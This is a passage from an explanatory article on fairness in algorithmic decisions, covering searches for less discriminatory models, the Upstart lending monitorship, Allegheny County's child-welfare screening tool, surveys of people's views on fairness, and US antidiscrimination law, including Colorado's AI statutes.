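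In *Consider the Alternatives*, Rothblum and Yona (2021) propose stating the tolerance as an exchange rate, γ (gamma), between accuracy and fairness. They would disqualify a model if a fairer one existed whose gain in fairness outweighed its loss of accuracy at that rate. In simplified form, if one point of accuracy is worth γ points of disparity, Z disqualifies Y whenever γ is below 8, because Z is one point less accurate but reduces the gap in selection rates by 8 points, from 14 to 6. The calculation makes the value judgement explicit, but someone still has to choose γ.

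### Where a search can go wrong

The model that looks fairest may look that way only by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, but chance makes the measured gaps vary with a standard deviation of one point. The lowest measured gap will typically be about 7.5 points, but that model's gap will be about 10 when the firm uses it on new applicants.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested how much of a reduction in the gap between groups' selection rates carries over to new data. They repeatedly drew up to 100 models from a pool of 10,000, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured its gap on another. On an income dataset, the gap fell by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model and how they varied it. One type also performed slightly better, and another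 performed worse. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the original gap was tiny, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

Even a successful search often missed the model with the smallest gap on the new data. With one type of model trained on the income data, the search found that model only 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a firm just because it considered and rejected a model that later turned out to be fairer.

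After a firm has used its model for a year, a plaintiff can also exploit chance by searching for another model that would have had a smaller gap among that year's applicants, even though nobody could have predicted the difference. Researchers call this "D-hacking". Laufer and colleagues show that measured results alone cannot define a valid alternative. For example, a rule could select exactly the known successes in the firm's old data and everyone in its new data. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap on the new data, but it would be useless. They propose asking whether a model can reasonably be expected to do as well on future applicants, which requires judgement about factors such as its complexity.

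Firms may object that an accurate model cannot avoid a disparity. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is true only above a certain level of performance. In the hiring example, a perfect model would select 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. Equalising these numbers would take 200 mistakes, or 10% of all decisions. A gap is therefore mathematically unavoidable only if the firm's model is more than 90% accurate, and Model X is only 84% accurate. However, the calculation assumes that decisions can depend on outcomes that no real model knows in advance, so it does not show that the firm could build a model this accurate with no gap.

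Another objection is that the search for a fairer model could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any fairer alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But given full information about the population, a firm can efficiently find a model close to the least discriminatory one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical rule for stopping. As a developer retrains her model, the method calculates an upper limit on the gains from further retraining, which holds with high probability. She could use this limit to show a court that more retraining was unlikely to help, though it would not cover gains from better data.

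A smaller gap can also hide worse decisions. Caro and Gillis (2024) warn that equalising outcomes may make lending decisions less accurate for the most vulnerable borrowers. Developers therefore need to check accuracy within each group as well as overall.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's online platform assesses personal loan applicants for banks, using a model that considers education as well as credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), the Fund, the Center and Upstart appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax to examine the model and look for fairer alternatives that were just as accurate.

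Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges with mostly minority students had the same average as the others. The monitor did not test the effect of these changes.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) describes the method. Upstart did not know applicants' race, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and looked for alternative models if the ratio was below 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and in later tests, though the exact figures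 were withheld from the public reports. The monitor stressed that this did not by itself show a breach of the law.

The monitor searched for alternatives by retraining the model with many combinations of inputs and different settings. It would not recommend a model that created a serious disparity for another group, but it allowed small changes. In its hypothetical example, an alternative that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 was acceptable even though it lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

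The monitor published its main results in a later report under the same title, Relman Colfax (2022). The report focused on two alternatives, Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart measured performance with a confidential error score that reflected both defaults and early repayments.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score (higher is worse) | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
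| Applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the ratio for Black applicants, but Model 4 improved it more and brought every group tested to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more from either model because it collects a fee for each loan, while its partners would have borne the expected losses. Those losses are uncertain because they were calculated as if the predictions of Upstart's existing model were correct. Model 2 was about as good as the existing model at identifying defaulters. Model 4 missed more of them but was less likely to label reliable borrowers as defaulters.

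The monitor had to decide how much worse an alternative model could score than the existing one. It divided Upstart's data into five parts, tested the existing model on each, and estimated that the average score had a standard error of 10 points. In repeated tests, about 68% of averages would fall within 10 points of the original and 95% within 20. The monitor set the tolerance at 10 points, reasoning that Upstart already accepted this much uncertainty when it used a model.

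The measurements were the same under every tolerance, but the result was not.

| Tolerance for a worse error score | Result |
|---|---|
| None, as Upstart preferred | Probably neither alternative |
| 5 points, about what the monitor's method gives with 15 test scores | Model 2 |
| 10 points, the monitor's choice | Model 2 |
| 20 points | Model 4 also qualifies |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had already updated its system before the analysis was finished. The argument then shifted to which tolerance Upstart should use in future, and the final report (Relman Colfax, 2024) describes an impasse.

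Upstart wanted to compare two models directly on the same data. Suppose its model scores 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 on five sets of loans, and an alternative scores five points worse on each. Four of the alternative's scores fall within the existing model's range, even though it is worse every time. Upstart was right that a direct comparison is better at detecting a real difference, but the monitor was asking whether a difference of that size would matter to the business, which a direct comparison does not show.

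The monitor's range does not fully answer the question either, because its width depends on how much test scores vary and how many tests there are, not on how much loss a lender can bear. With 15 test scores instead of five, the tolerance would have been about 5 points, which the monitor thought was probably too narrow. The loss from choosing Model 2 would have been the same with either number of scores.

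A separate test gave the monitor's position some support. A simpler version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative were trained on loans made before December 2018. The alternative scored 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the monitor had used data from later years to decide which inputs the alternative should omit, so the 2019 loans were not a fully independent test.

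Upstart argued that its business depended on giving investors the most accurate predictions. The monitor replied that a fairer model will usually be slightly less accurate, because the developer built the original to be accurate. If a lender accepts no loss of accuracy, it may regularly search for fairer models and almost never adopt one, which the monitor said could reduce testing to "window-dressing". Upstart typically did not replace a model for an improvement of less than one point, so it already treated some differences as too small to act on.

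Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including searching for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes a search method the company developed, in which a second model checks the first for disparities and provides feedback to reduce them. Citing costs, Upstart planned to use this method for disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80, and to use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor did not verify how well the new method worked.

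### What a search can settle

A search can show whether a disparity is necessary for a given level of accuracy. Once a search finds Model Y, the hiring firm cannot say that it had to use Model X because of its data. If a thorough search finds no model like Y, an advocate cannot blame the disparity on a careless choice among similar models, but she can still challenge the tolerance, the inputs or the outcome the firm chose to predict.

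The search tests every candidate model against the same record of past outcomes. Upstart's training data covered only loans that it had made, so a search could not reveal any reliable Black applicants whom it had wrongly refused. The company blamed the disparities in approvals on "decades of racial inequities, including credit scores" in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. A search might find a model that doesn't use credit scores, but it would not change how those inequities had affected people's ability to repay.

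If its records are wrong, a firm can reject the better model. In the version of the hiring example with faulty ratings, the rule that found the overlooked good workers in group B makes fewer real mistakes than Model X. But if group A's results stay the same, the rule's accuracy measured against the ratings is 10.5 points lower than Model X's, so a firm willing to lose only one or two points of accuracy would discard it.

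Rothblum and Yona note that if data are biased enough, every model that looks accurate may be extremely unfair, so a developer should not always insist on staying close to the highest measured accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) also cautions that finding a fairer model does not excuse using a fundamentally flawed algorithm. The hiring firm could widen its tolerance to 11 points, but it would admit many models that really are worse, and the ratings would not show which ones. It would do better to compare the models against outsiders' grades for a sample of its recruits' work.

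## What affected people, staff and developers consider fair

Researchers cannot determine from data how much accuracy a system should give up, or for which kind of equality, so some have asked the people involved. A common assumption is that developers want accuracy, staff want scores that mean the same for everyone, and the people being scored want equal error rates or equal selection rates. Public disputes encourage this view, since Northpointe defended COMPAS by pointing to its precision and Upstart did not want to accept any loss of accuracy.

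Some evidence suggests that people's views of fairness depend on their role. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of loan decisions in which data scientists preferred to compare groups, while lending experts cared mainly about whether similar individuals were treated similarly. But researchers also find disagreement when they interview people in the same role.

### A child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania

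In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on calls reporting possible child abuse or neglect. The tool combines county records about the child and the adults involved, including earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of public assistance. It estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years. A call screener sees the score and decides whether the county should investigate. Foster care placement is used as a proxy for serious harm, but it also depends on decisions by officials and courts.

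Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that such tools oversample the poor, because families who rely on public services leave more records. Many agencies think it would be wrong to ignore data that could protect a child, and screeners struggle to use so many records consistently. The county had researchers analyse the ethics of the tool before launch and commissioned an independent evaluation afterwards.

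Much of the argument has been about race, because Black children are over-represented among the children US agencies investigate and place in foster care. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) examined four years of call screening in the county. If workers had followed the tool alone, the shares of Black and white children investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. The workers' actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. County officials called the comparison hypothetical and said workers could always overrule the tool.

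In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group criticised the tool's design. They objected, for example, to the use of data on whether a family member had ever been in jail, because a family can never escape such a record. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into concerns about how the tool treated families with disabilities.

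In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people about a simplified version of the tool, which labelled each case high or low risk. Eight were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents. In video calls of about 90 minutes, participants explored artificial cases modelled on the county's data and explained their thinking. The researchers asked whether a fair tool should meet each of three requirements for five traits: the child's age and sex, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged abuser's sex.

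| Should a fair tool do this? | Yes, for the child's age | Yes, for the family's race | Yes, across all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the trait out of the prediction | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 42% |
| Label equal shares of each group high risk (demographic parity) | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 43% |
| Have equal false positive and false negative rates (error-rate balance) | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 67% |

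The social workers and the parents showed no difference in their patterns of answers. Four people rejected error-rate balance, two from each group.

People who gave the same answer could also want different things. One social worker supported equal error rates but did not want to lower accuracy, while one parent would have accepted lower accuracy for one group to match the other. Another social worker rejected equal error rates because she didn't want to make the tool less accurate for any group. She also wanted its past inaccuracies to stay visible, so that staff could find the causes and improve the tool.

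They also disagreed about whether the tool's predictions should match past data. One social-work student wanted its high-risk predictions to match historical data on which groups suffered abuse, although she recognised that some groups might be under-reported. Another student wanted the tool to give families of colour priority, arguing that a fair system should direct help to people who need it. That makes sense if an investigation brings help, but a parent who fears losing a child may see the same priority as a burden.

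Some participants shared a concern about racism but disagreed about the remedy. One parent wanted to use race only for reporting disparities and to leave it out of the predictions so that racism would not influence them. A social worker wanted the tool to consider race so that it could counteract bias.

The percentages are less precise than they look because participants understood the questions differently. Some took "Should a fair algorithm do this?" to be about whether equality was enough for fairness, others about whether fairness required equality, and others about whether someone should force the tool to achieve it. One parent answered no to demographic parity because he thought a fair tool didn't have to satisfy it, although he considered similar rates desirable.

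Participants also disagreed when they judged individual cases. The researchers showed them 14 pairs of cases and asked which child, if either, the tool should prioritise. All 12 participants agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was much more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people prioritised the younger child and five wanted equal priority.

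For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues did not interview children or parents who had dealt with the county's child-welfare system, so their findings do not cover the views of investigated families. The interviews show that people in similar roles can disagree, but 12 people are too few to estimate how common each view is.

### What larger surveys found

Surveys reach more people but have to simplify the choice. For *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. In each round, participants saw ten imaginary people, their actual outcomes and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, then answered the question "Which of the two algorithms is more discriminatory?" A program used each answer to choose the next round,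 for up to 20 rounds, to narrow down which of four fairness tests the person seemed to be using.

The answers fitted demographic parity, which compares selection rates, for 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. The other three tests compared overall error rates, false negative rates, and the share of positive predictions that were wrong. None of these fitted more than 4% of participants, and the program could not confidently classify the rest. The four tests did not include false positive rates, the basis of ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS. When the researchers removed demographic parity and added other tests, including one for false positive rates, they could not confidently match most people to any test.

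In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked 502 online workers to choose between two imperfect models for bail decisions and got a different result. In one comparison, the first model wrongly denied bail to 35% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants who would have appeared for trial, but it was 79% accurate for one race and 53% accurate for the other. The second model was 61% accurate for both races, but its rates of wrongful denial were 45% for one and 24% for the other.

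| Group at a disadvantage | Preferred equal false positive rates | Preferred equal accuracy | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 54% | 15% | 32% |
| Black defendants | 57% | 18% | 25% |

These results do not show that people would side with ProPublica over Northpointe. Accuracy here meant the share of all predictions that were correct, whereas Northpointe had defended equal precision, which counts only the people who were flagged. If the groups were the same size, the model with equal false positive rates was also more accurate overall (66% compared with 61%), which may have added to its appeal.

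In another comparison, people preferred equal false positive rates to equal rates of bail by 47% to 16% when the unequal model disadvantaged white defendants, but had no clear preference when it disadvantaged Black defendants. In the nine conditions without a statistically significant preference, at least 24% of people favoured each side. Harrison and colleagues conclude that a developer who asks the public to vote is unlikely to find a consensus.

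Most participants also preferred a human judge to either model, significantly so in eight of the study's 12 conditions. Many thought a judge could consider each case individually, although some preferred a model because judges can be biased.

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how people react to algorithms that correct past outcomes. They assigned 598 Americans to a hiring scenario and 595 to a bail scenario. Some participants read about an algorithm that was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group. Others read about one that favoured historically marginalised people over others with similar qualifications or criminal records. A third group read about one that favoured historically privileged people, and a control group learned nothing about whom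 the algorithm favoured.

On average, people rated the equal algorithm highest. For hiring, they rated the algorithm favouring marginalised people above the one favouring privileged people, but for bail they rated the two about equally badly. After allowing for other factors, the type of algorithm accounted for 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail.

Support for algorithms that favour marginalised people depended partly on participants' politics and race. For hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported such an algorithm more. For bail decisions, participants from racial minorities rated it as fairer than white participants did. But each of these differences accounted for only about 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings, so politics and race were weak predictors of a person's opinion.

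The phrase "similar qualifications" in the question also implies that people with similar records have similar ability, which is one of the points in dispute over past discrimination. If discrimination has kept one group out of good jobs, two people with similar records may not have similar ability. People who rejected favouring one of two equally able applicants might accept correcting a record that understates someone's ability.

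### Why the answers differ

The surveys' results differ partly because each survey made different information easy to see. In the study by Srivastava and colleagues, participants could simply count how many women or Black people an algorithm had labelled likely to reoffend. To compare false negative rates, they had to find the people who had reoffended and then count how many of them the algorithm had labelled unlikely to do so. One participant whose answers fitted demographic parity complained that an algorithm expected only Black women to reoffend, but didn't mention whether they had.

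The researchers tried to remove this difficulty by calculating the rates for 20 people in each scenario. Demographic parity still matched the responses of 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only nine of the 20 in the cancer scenario. Harrison and colleagues showed all their participants the relevant rates in bar charts. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021), a study of 80 people, found that the way results were displayed significantly changed people's judgments of their fairness.

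People may also judge a model unbiased without judging it fair. In the bail survey, 39% of participants rated at least one model as having little or no bias but not being very fair. One explained that a model that wrongly denied bail to 35% of both races was unbiased but still made too many mistakes. A survey with questions only about discrimination can miss this objection.

People also care about why groups have different results. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate the fairness of systems for detecting cancer. Most participants considered themselves fairly knowledgeable about machine learning. In one question, a model trained only on data from Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on data from Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems on a scale from 1 to 7.

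| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both match the better model | 88% | 88% |
| Both match the average | 83% | 83% |
| Each matches its own model | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, people preferred a final system with equal accuracy. When the models differed in accuracy, people gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. This is surprising, because the equally accurate system would help patients of Race B without harming those of Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original accuracy figures as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that a system could reach 88% accuracy for Race B.

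Participants most clearly preferred to keep the difference when the group with less training data had better results, since a shortage of data could not explain the other group's worse results. When the group with more data did better, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. This fits the idea that people accept a difference more readily if they think one group's cases are harder to predict than if they blame how the data were collected. The participants were mainly young, well-educated people with technical backgrounds, so the study provides little evidence about patients in general.

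People's choices also depend on the stakes and on how much accuracy they must give up for equality. Srivastava and colleagues offered a choice of three algorithms. The first was 89% accurate for women and 99% for men, the second 90% and 92%, and the third 86% for both. More people chose the most accurate algorithm for predicting skin cancer than for predicting the severity of flu, and more chose it for jail sentences than for bail. However, the equal option was less accurate than either alternative for both women and men, so people who rejected it might have been unwilling to harm both sexes for the sake of equality.

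*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) gave participants a similar choice, between several combinations of bias and inaccuracy. They significantly preferred high bias with no inaccuracy for decisions about prison, mortgages and insurance. For jobs, no option was a clear favourite. An algorithm that is never wrong about the recorded outcome matches the record exactly, so whether these participants would also accept a biased record depends on what they thought "accurate" meant.

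A person's own stake has a less consistent effect. Participants in the Srivastava study had nothing to gain or lose, and the researchers warned that people might answer differently if an algorithm could affect them. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience influenced which information people considered fair to use in bail decisions. However, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) reports that in one part of an experiment where people dealt directly with a model, bias concerning their own group did not reliably change how fair they thought the model was. Only ten of the 502 people in the bail survey explained their choice by saying which race was at a disadvantage, although others may have had the same reason without stating it.

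### Ways of reaching a joint choice

If people in the same role disagree, an organisation cannot learn what the whole group wants by consulting one representative. Researchers have tried combining many people's views through votes, negotiation and complaints.

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed WeBuildAI, a method that models each participant's preferences and counts each model's choice as a vote. They tested it with a food-rescue service that had to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Participants from the service's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and employees compared pairs of possible recipients, such as a nearby food pantry and a more distant one in a poorer area. The researchers used the answers to model how each person weighed distance against need.

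For each new donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings using the Borda rule, which gives points by position. With four recipients, the one a model ranks first gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. The recipient with the most points comes first in the combined ranking. This favours recipients that many models rank fairly high, even if few rank them first.

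Participants felt that their models represented their beliefs, and the researchers reported that the method improved how the service distributed food. It also revealed inconsistencies in how employees had been making decisions. But the people who ate the food had no voting group of their own, so their interests depended on how well the other groups understood them.

In EARN Fairness, Luo and colleagues asked people to choose among fairness tests directly. They used a credit-scoring model to explain eight tests to 18 people without a background in AI, then asked each person to rank three. Seven people put conditional demographic parity first, which requires, for example, equal approval rates for people with the same kind of job. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which requires the same decision whatever a person's sex, age or foreign-worker status. Five chose consistency, which requires similar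 decisions for similar people. Two people put two tests first. Nobody ranked ordinary demographic parity first, although it had fitted most answers in the Srivastava study.

The participants also disagreed about how large a gap between groups a fair system could have, and their answers ranged from 0% to 30%. Only two of the 18 agreed with each other on the limits for groups, for subgroups such as young women, and for individuals.

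They then met in three teams, though one person was absent. The first team agreed to follow the majority and dropped the least popular tests, but then split three to three. It settled on conditional demographic parity, with counterfactual fairness as a second check if someone complained. The second team would accept only a unanimous decision, and nobody changed their mind after hearing the others' reasons. It eventually combined conditional parity with both individual tests. Two people did much of the talking in the third team's debate, and the team chose counterfactual fairness first and conditional parity second.

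All three teams combined standards of fairness instead of choosing one, but the combined standards can conflict. Suppose a bank approves skilled workers whose savings exceed a set amount, and 60% of the male skilled workers and 45% of the female ones qualify. If the bank ignores sex, changing the sex on an application never changes the decision, but the approval rates for men and women with the same kind of job differ by 15 percentage points. If the bank lowers the amount for women until 60% qualify, the rates match, but it would refuse some of those women if their applications listed them as men.

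The bank could avoid the conflict by comparing only people with similar savings, but the team would then have to agree that savings are a legitimate reason for unequal approval rates. One participant warned that characteristics such as employment and credit history may depend on age. The teams agreed on tests but did not have to make a lending system pass them.

The participants were potential borrowers. No loan officers, bank owners or regulators took part, so the study does not show whether groups with different responsibilities could reach the same compromises. The way votes were counted would also have affected the result. More people ranked counterfactual fairness first than ranked consistency first, but consistency came second overall when Luo and colleagues gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

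*Beyond Individual and Group Fairness* (Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues, 2020) proposes using complaints to decide which fairness tests a system should meet over time. The method starts with a list of tests and a record of which ones conflict. Meeting a new test requires work, such as collecting more data, and means giving up any test that conflicts with it. The system then receives complaints about the tests it fails. At each step, an algorithm decides whether to change tests or wait, trying to keep the combined burden of changes and complaints low.

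Suppose a court's system has equal precision and receives 30 complaints a month about unequal error rates. If it switched to equal error rates, it would receive 20 a month about unequal precision. If the burden of switching is equivalent to 100 complaints, the reduction of 10 complaints a month would offset it after ten months. The court does not know these numbers at the start, so the algorithm first has to try different combinations of tests and observe the complaints.

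Awasthi and colleagues call this approach more democratic than a fixed definition of fairness, but acknowledge that a fixed definition may be more convenient for regulators. They tested the algorithms only on artificial data. The method depends on people knowing that something is wrong and being able to complain. People who don't know that a system has scored them may not complain. Counting complaints can also put a smaller problem ahead of a larger one. If a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 1% complain, it receives 10 complaints, but if another mistake affects 100 people and 20% complain, it receives 20.

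### Whether agreement makes a test fair

People's opinions are evidence of what they will accept, but *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) points out that using them to choose a fairness test assumes that people are good judges of fairness. A majority can agree to something that treats a minority badly. Agreement can also depend on things that have little to do with justice, such as a bar chart, the wording of a question or who speaks most in a meeting.

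Agreeing on a test also does not correct the records used to apply it. In the hiring example with faulty ratings, everyone might agree that hit rates should be equal and approve the firm's system, even though it passes that test only because supervisors marked down good workers in group B.

Asking people to choose among fairness tests also leaves out those who object to the system itself. Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted the city to stop its welfare project, and many people in the bail survey preferred a judge even when they considered a model unbiased. Organisers can include the option of using no system, but they may then have to compare the system with staff who are also biased.

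Consultation can still improve a decision by revealing facts that developers have missed. A proposed schedule for Boston's schools was supposed to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. Its designers had not accounted for families with children at different schools, especially poorer parents with inflexible working hours, and the schedule failed for lack of support.

The same kind of knowledge can expose errors in a record. One social worker whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed pointed out that children under five are not yet at school, so fewer adults see them regularly. Older children may therefore have more reports of abuse without suffering more of it. A county could then look for evidence of harm that does not depend on teachers' reports before deciding how closely its predictions should match past referrals.

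## What the law requires and forbids

An organisation may adopt what staff, developers and affected people agree on only if the law allows it. US employment law has two rules, both from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, that can conflict. Disparate impact law can require an employer to change a practice because of its effect on a group. Disparate treatment law limits how far the employer may consider group membership when it makes the change. Since 2025, the federal government has tried to narrow disparate impact law.

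### Griggs and Ricci

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. In 1960, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. Employees hired before the requirement had done the same jobs well without a diploma. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to job performance.

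Congress wrote this rule into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memo that argues for a narrow reading of the rule, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
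3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

In the hiring example, group B's selection rate fails the 80 percent rule, a rough test from 1978 federal guidelines. The firm could answer that its precision is the same for both groups. The applicants could then point to Model Y, which is just as accurate and has a smaller gap.

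The second step gives applicants a chance to challenge the record. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), a company defended its tests with a study linking scores to supervisors' rankings of employees. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. The hiring firm has the same problem if its ratings are faulty. The employer has the burden of proof at this step, so doubts about the ratings count against it.

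*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how disparate treatment law limits what an employer can do about a test with racially unequal results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant. The pass rate was 58% for white candidates, 32% for Black candidates and 20% for Hispanic candidates, and all ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and firefighters who had done well on the exam sued.

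The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim, but the city had no strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may still consider how to make it fair to people of every race.

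### Thresholds set by group

The hiring firm could close its gap in selection rates by setting a lower threshold for group B. *Griggs* may give it a reason to act, but *Ricci* makes this method very risky, because group membership would decide the result for anyone whose score fell between the two thresholds. The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by group forbids this for employment tests, however strong the firm's evidence. Lawyers could argue about whether a score calculated from a CV is a "test", but the general rule against disparate treatment applies either way.

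Disparate treatment law also restricts systems that match past outcomes. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay about 15% more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Supreme Court found that the employer had violated Title VII, which protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. A US employer whose hiring score deducted points for being female, as Austria's employment formula did, could not defend the deduction by showing that it was accurate.

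Criminal courts have more freedom. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing court to consider a COMPAS score that took sex into account, because including sex made the score more accurate. Title VII does not cover defendants, and under *Washington v. Davis* (1976) an unequal effect does not by itself violate the Constitution. A Black defendant in Broward County could not have won an equal-protection case with ProPublica's error rates alone.

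A firm takes less legal risk if it corrects its system without treating anyone differently by group. For example, it could retrain the model on grades that outsiders give recruits' work and apply one threshold to everyone. It also takes less risk if it chooses between models before anyone applies, because it is then designing a test. Switching models after seeing whom it is about to hire puts the firm closer to New Haven's position.

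### Colorado's first law and the challenge to it

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law on discrimination by AI systems. It defined algorithmic discrimination as use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" disfavouring people because of traits such as age, race or sex. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Because the definition covered only unlawful effects, the statute did not require equal selection rates. The law also exempted systems used to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Legislators later delayed its start from February to June 2026.

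In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which criticised Colorado's law for potentially forcing AI models to give false results. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. According to Inside Privacy (2026), it also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain how that law applies when developers alter outputs to meet state requirements.

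The order's criticism assumes that a model's results are true until someone corrects them, which is a version of what Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get".

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the Colorado law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact based on traits such as race and sex, and by permitting some discrimination intended to advance diversity. The second argument concerns one exemption, which Colorado could have removed. But if a duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact is unconstitutional, other disparate impact laws are in doubt too.

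Before any ruling on these arguments, the court granted a joint request from xAI and Colorado's attorney general and ordered the attorney general not to start enforcement until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), also covered any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session.

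### Colorado's replacement law

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. He had criticised the first law as too complex when he signed it, and businesses had lobbied against it for two years. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless the litigation delays it.

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
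| Risk-management program and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice before a system is used | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Right to correct inaccurate personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The new law mainly gives rights to individuals, and these do little to correct a biased record. Suppose the hiring firm rejects a good applicant from group B because its model learned from supervisors' unfairly low ratings of earlier recruits. She can correct a mistake in her own employment history, but not those ratings, because they are about other people. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law does not require anyone to correct a system's opinions, predictions or scores.

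She can ask for human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system, must consider the relevant evidence and may not simply defer to the score. The review could get her application approved without revealing that the model underrates her whole group. Someone would have to compare many decisions to discover that, and the new law drops the assessments that required deployers to check for it.

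Colorado's other antidiscrimination laws still apply. If someone sues under them over an automated decision, SB 26-189 divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault. A developer is generally not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended or documented.

### The FTC's draft on "suppression of accuracy"

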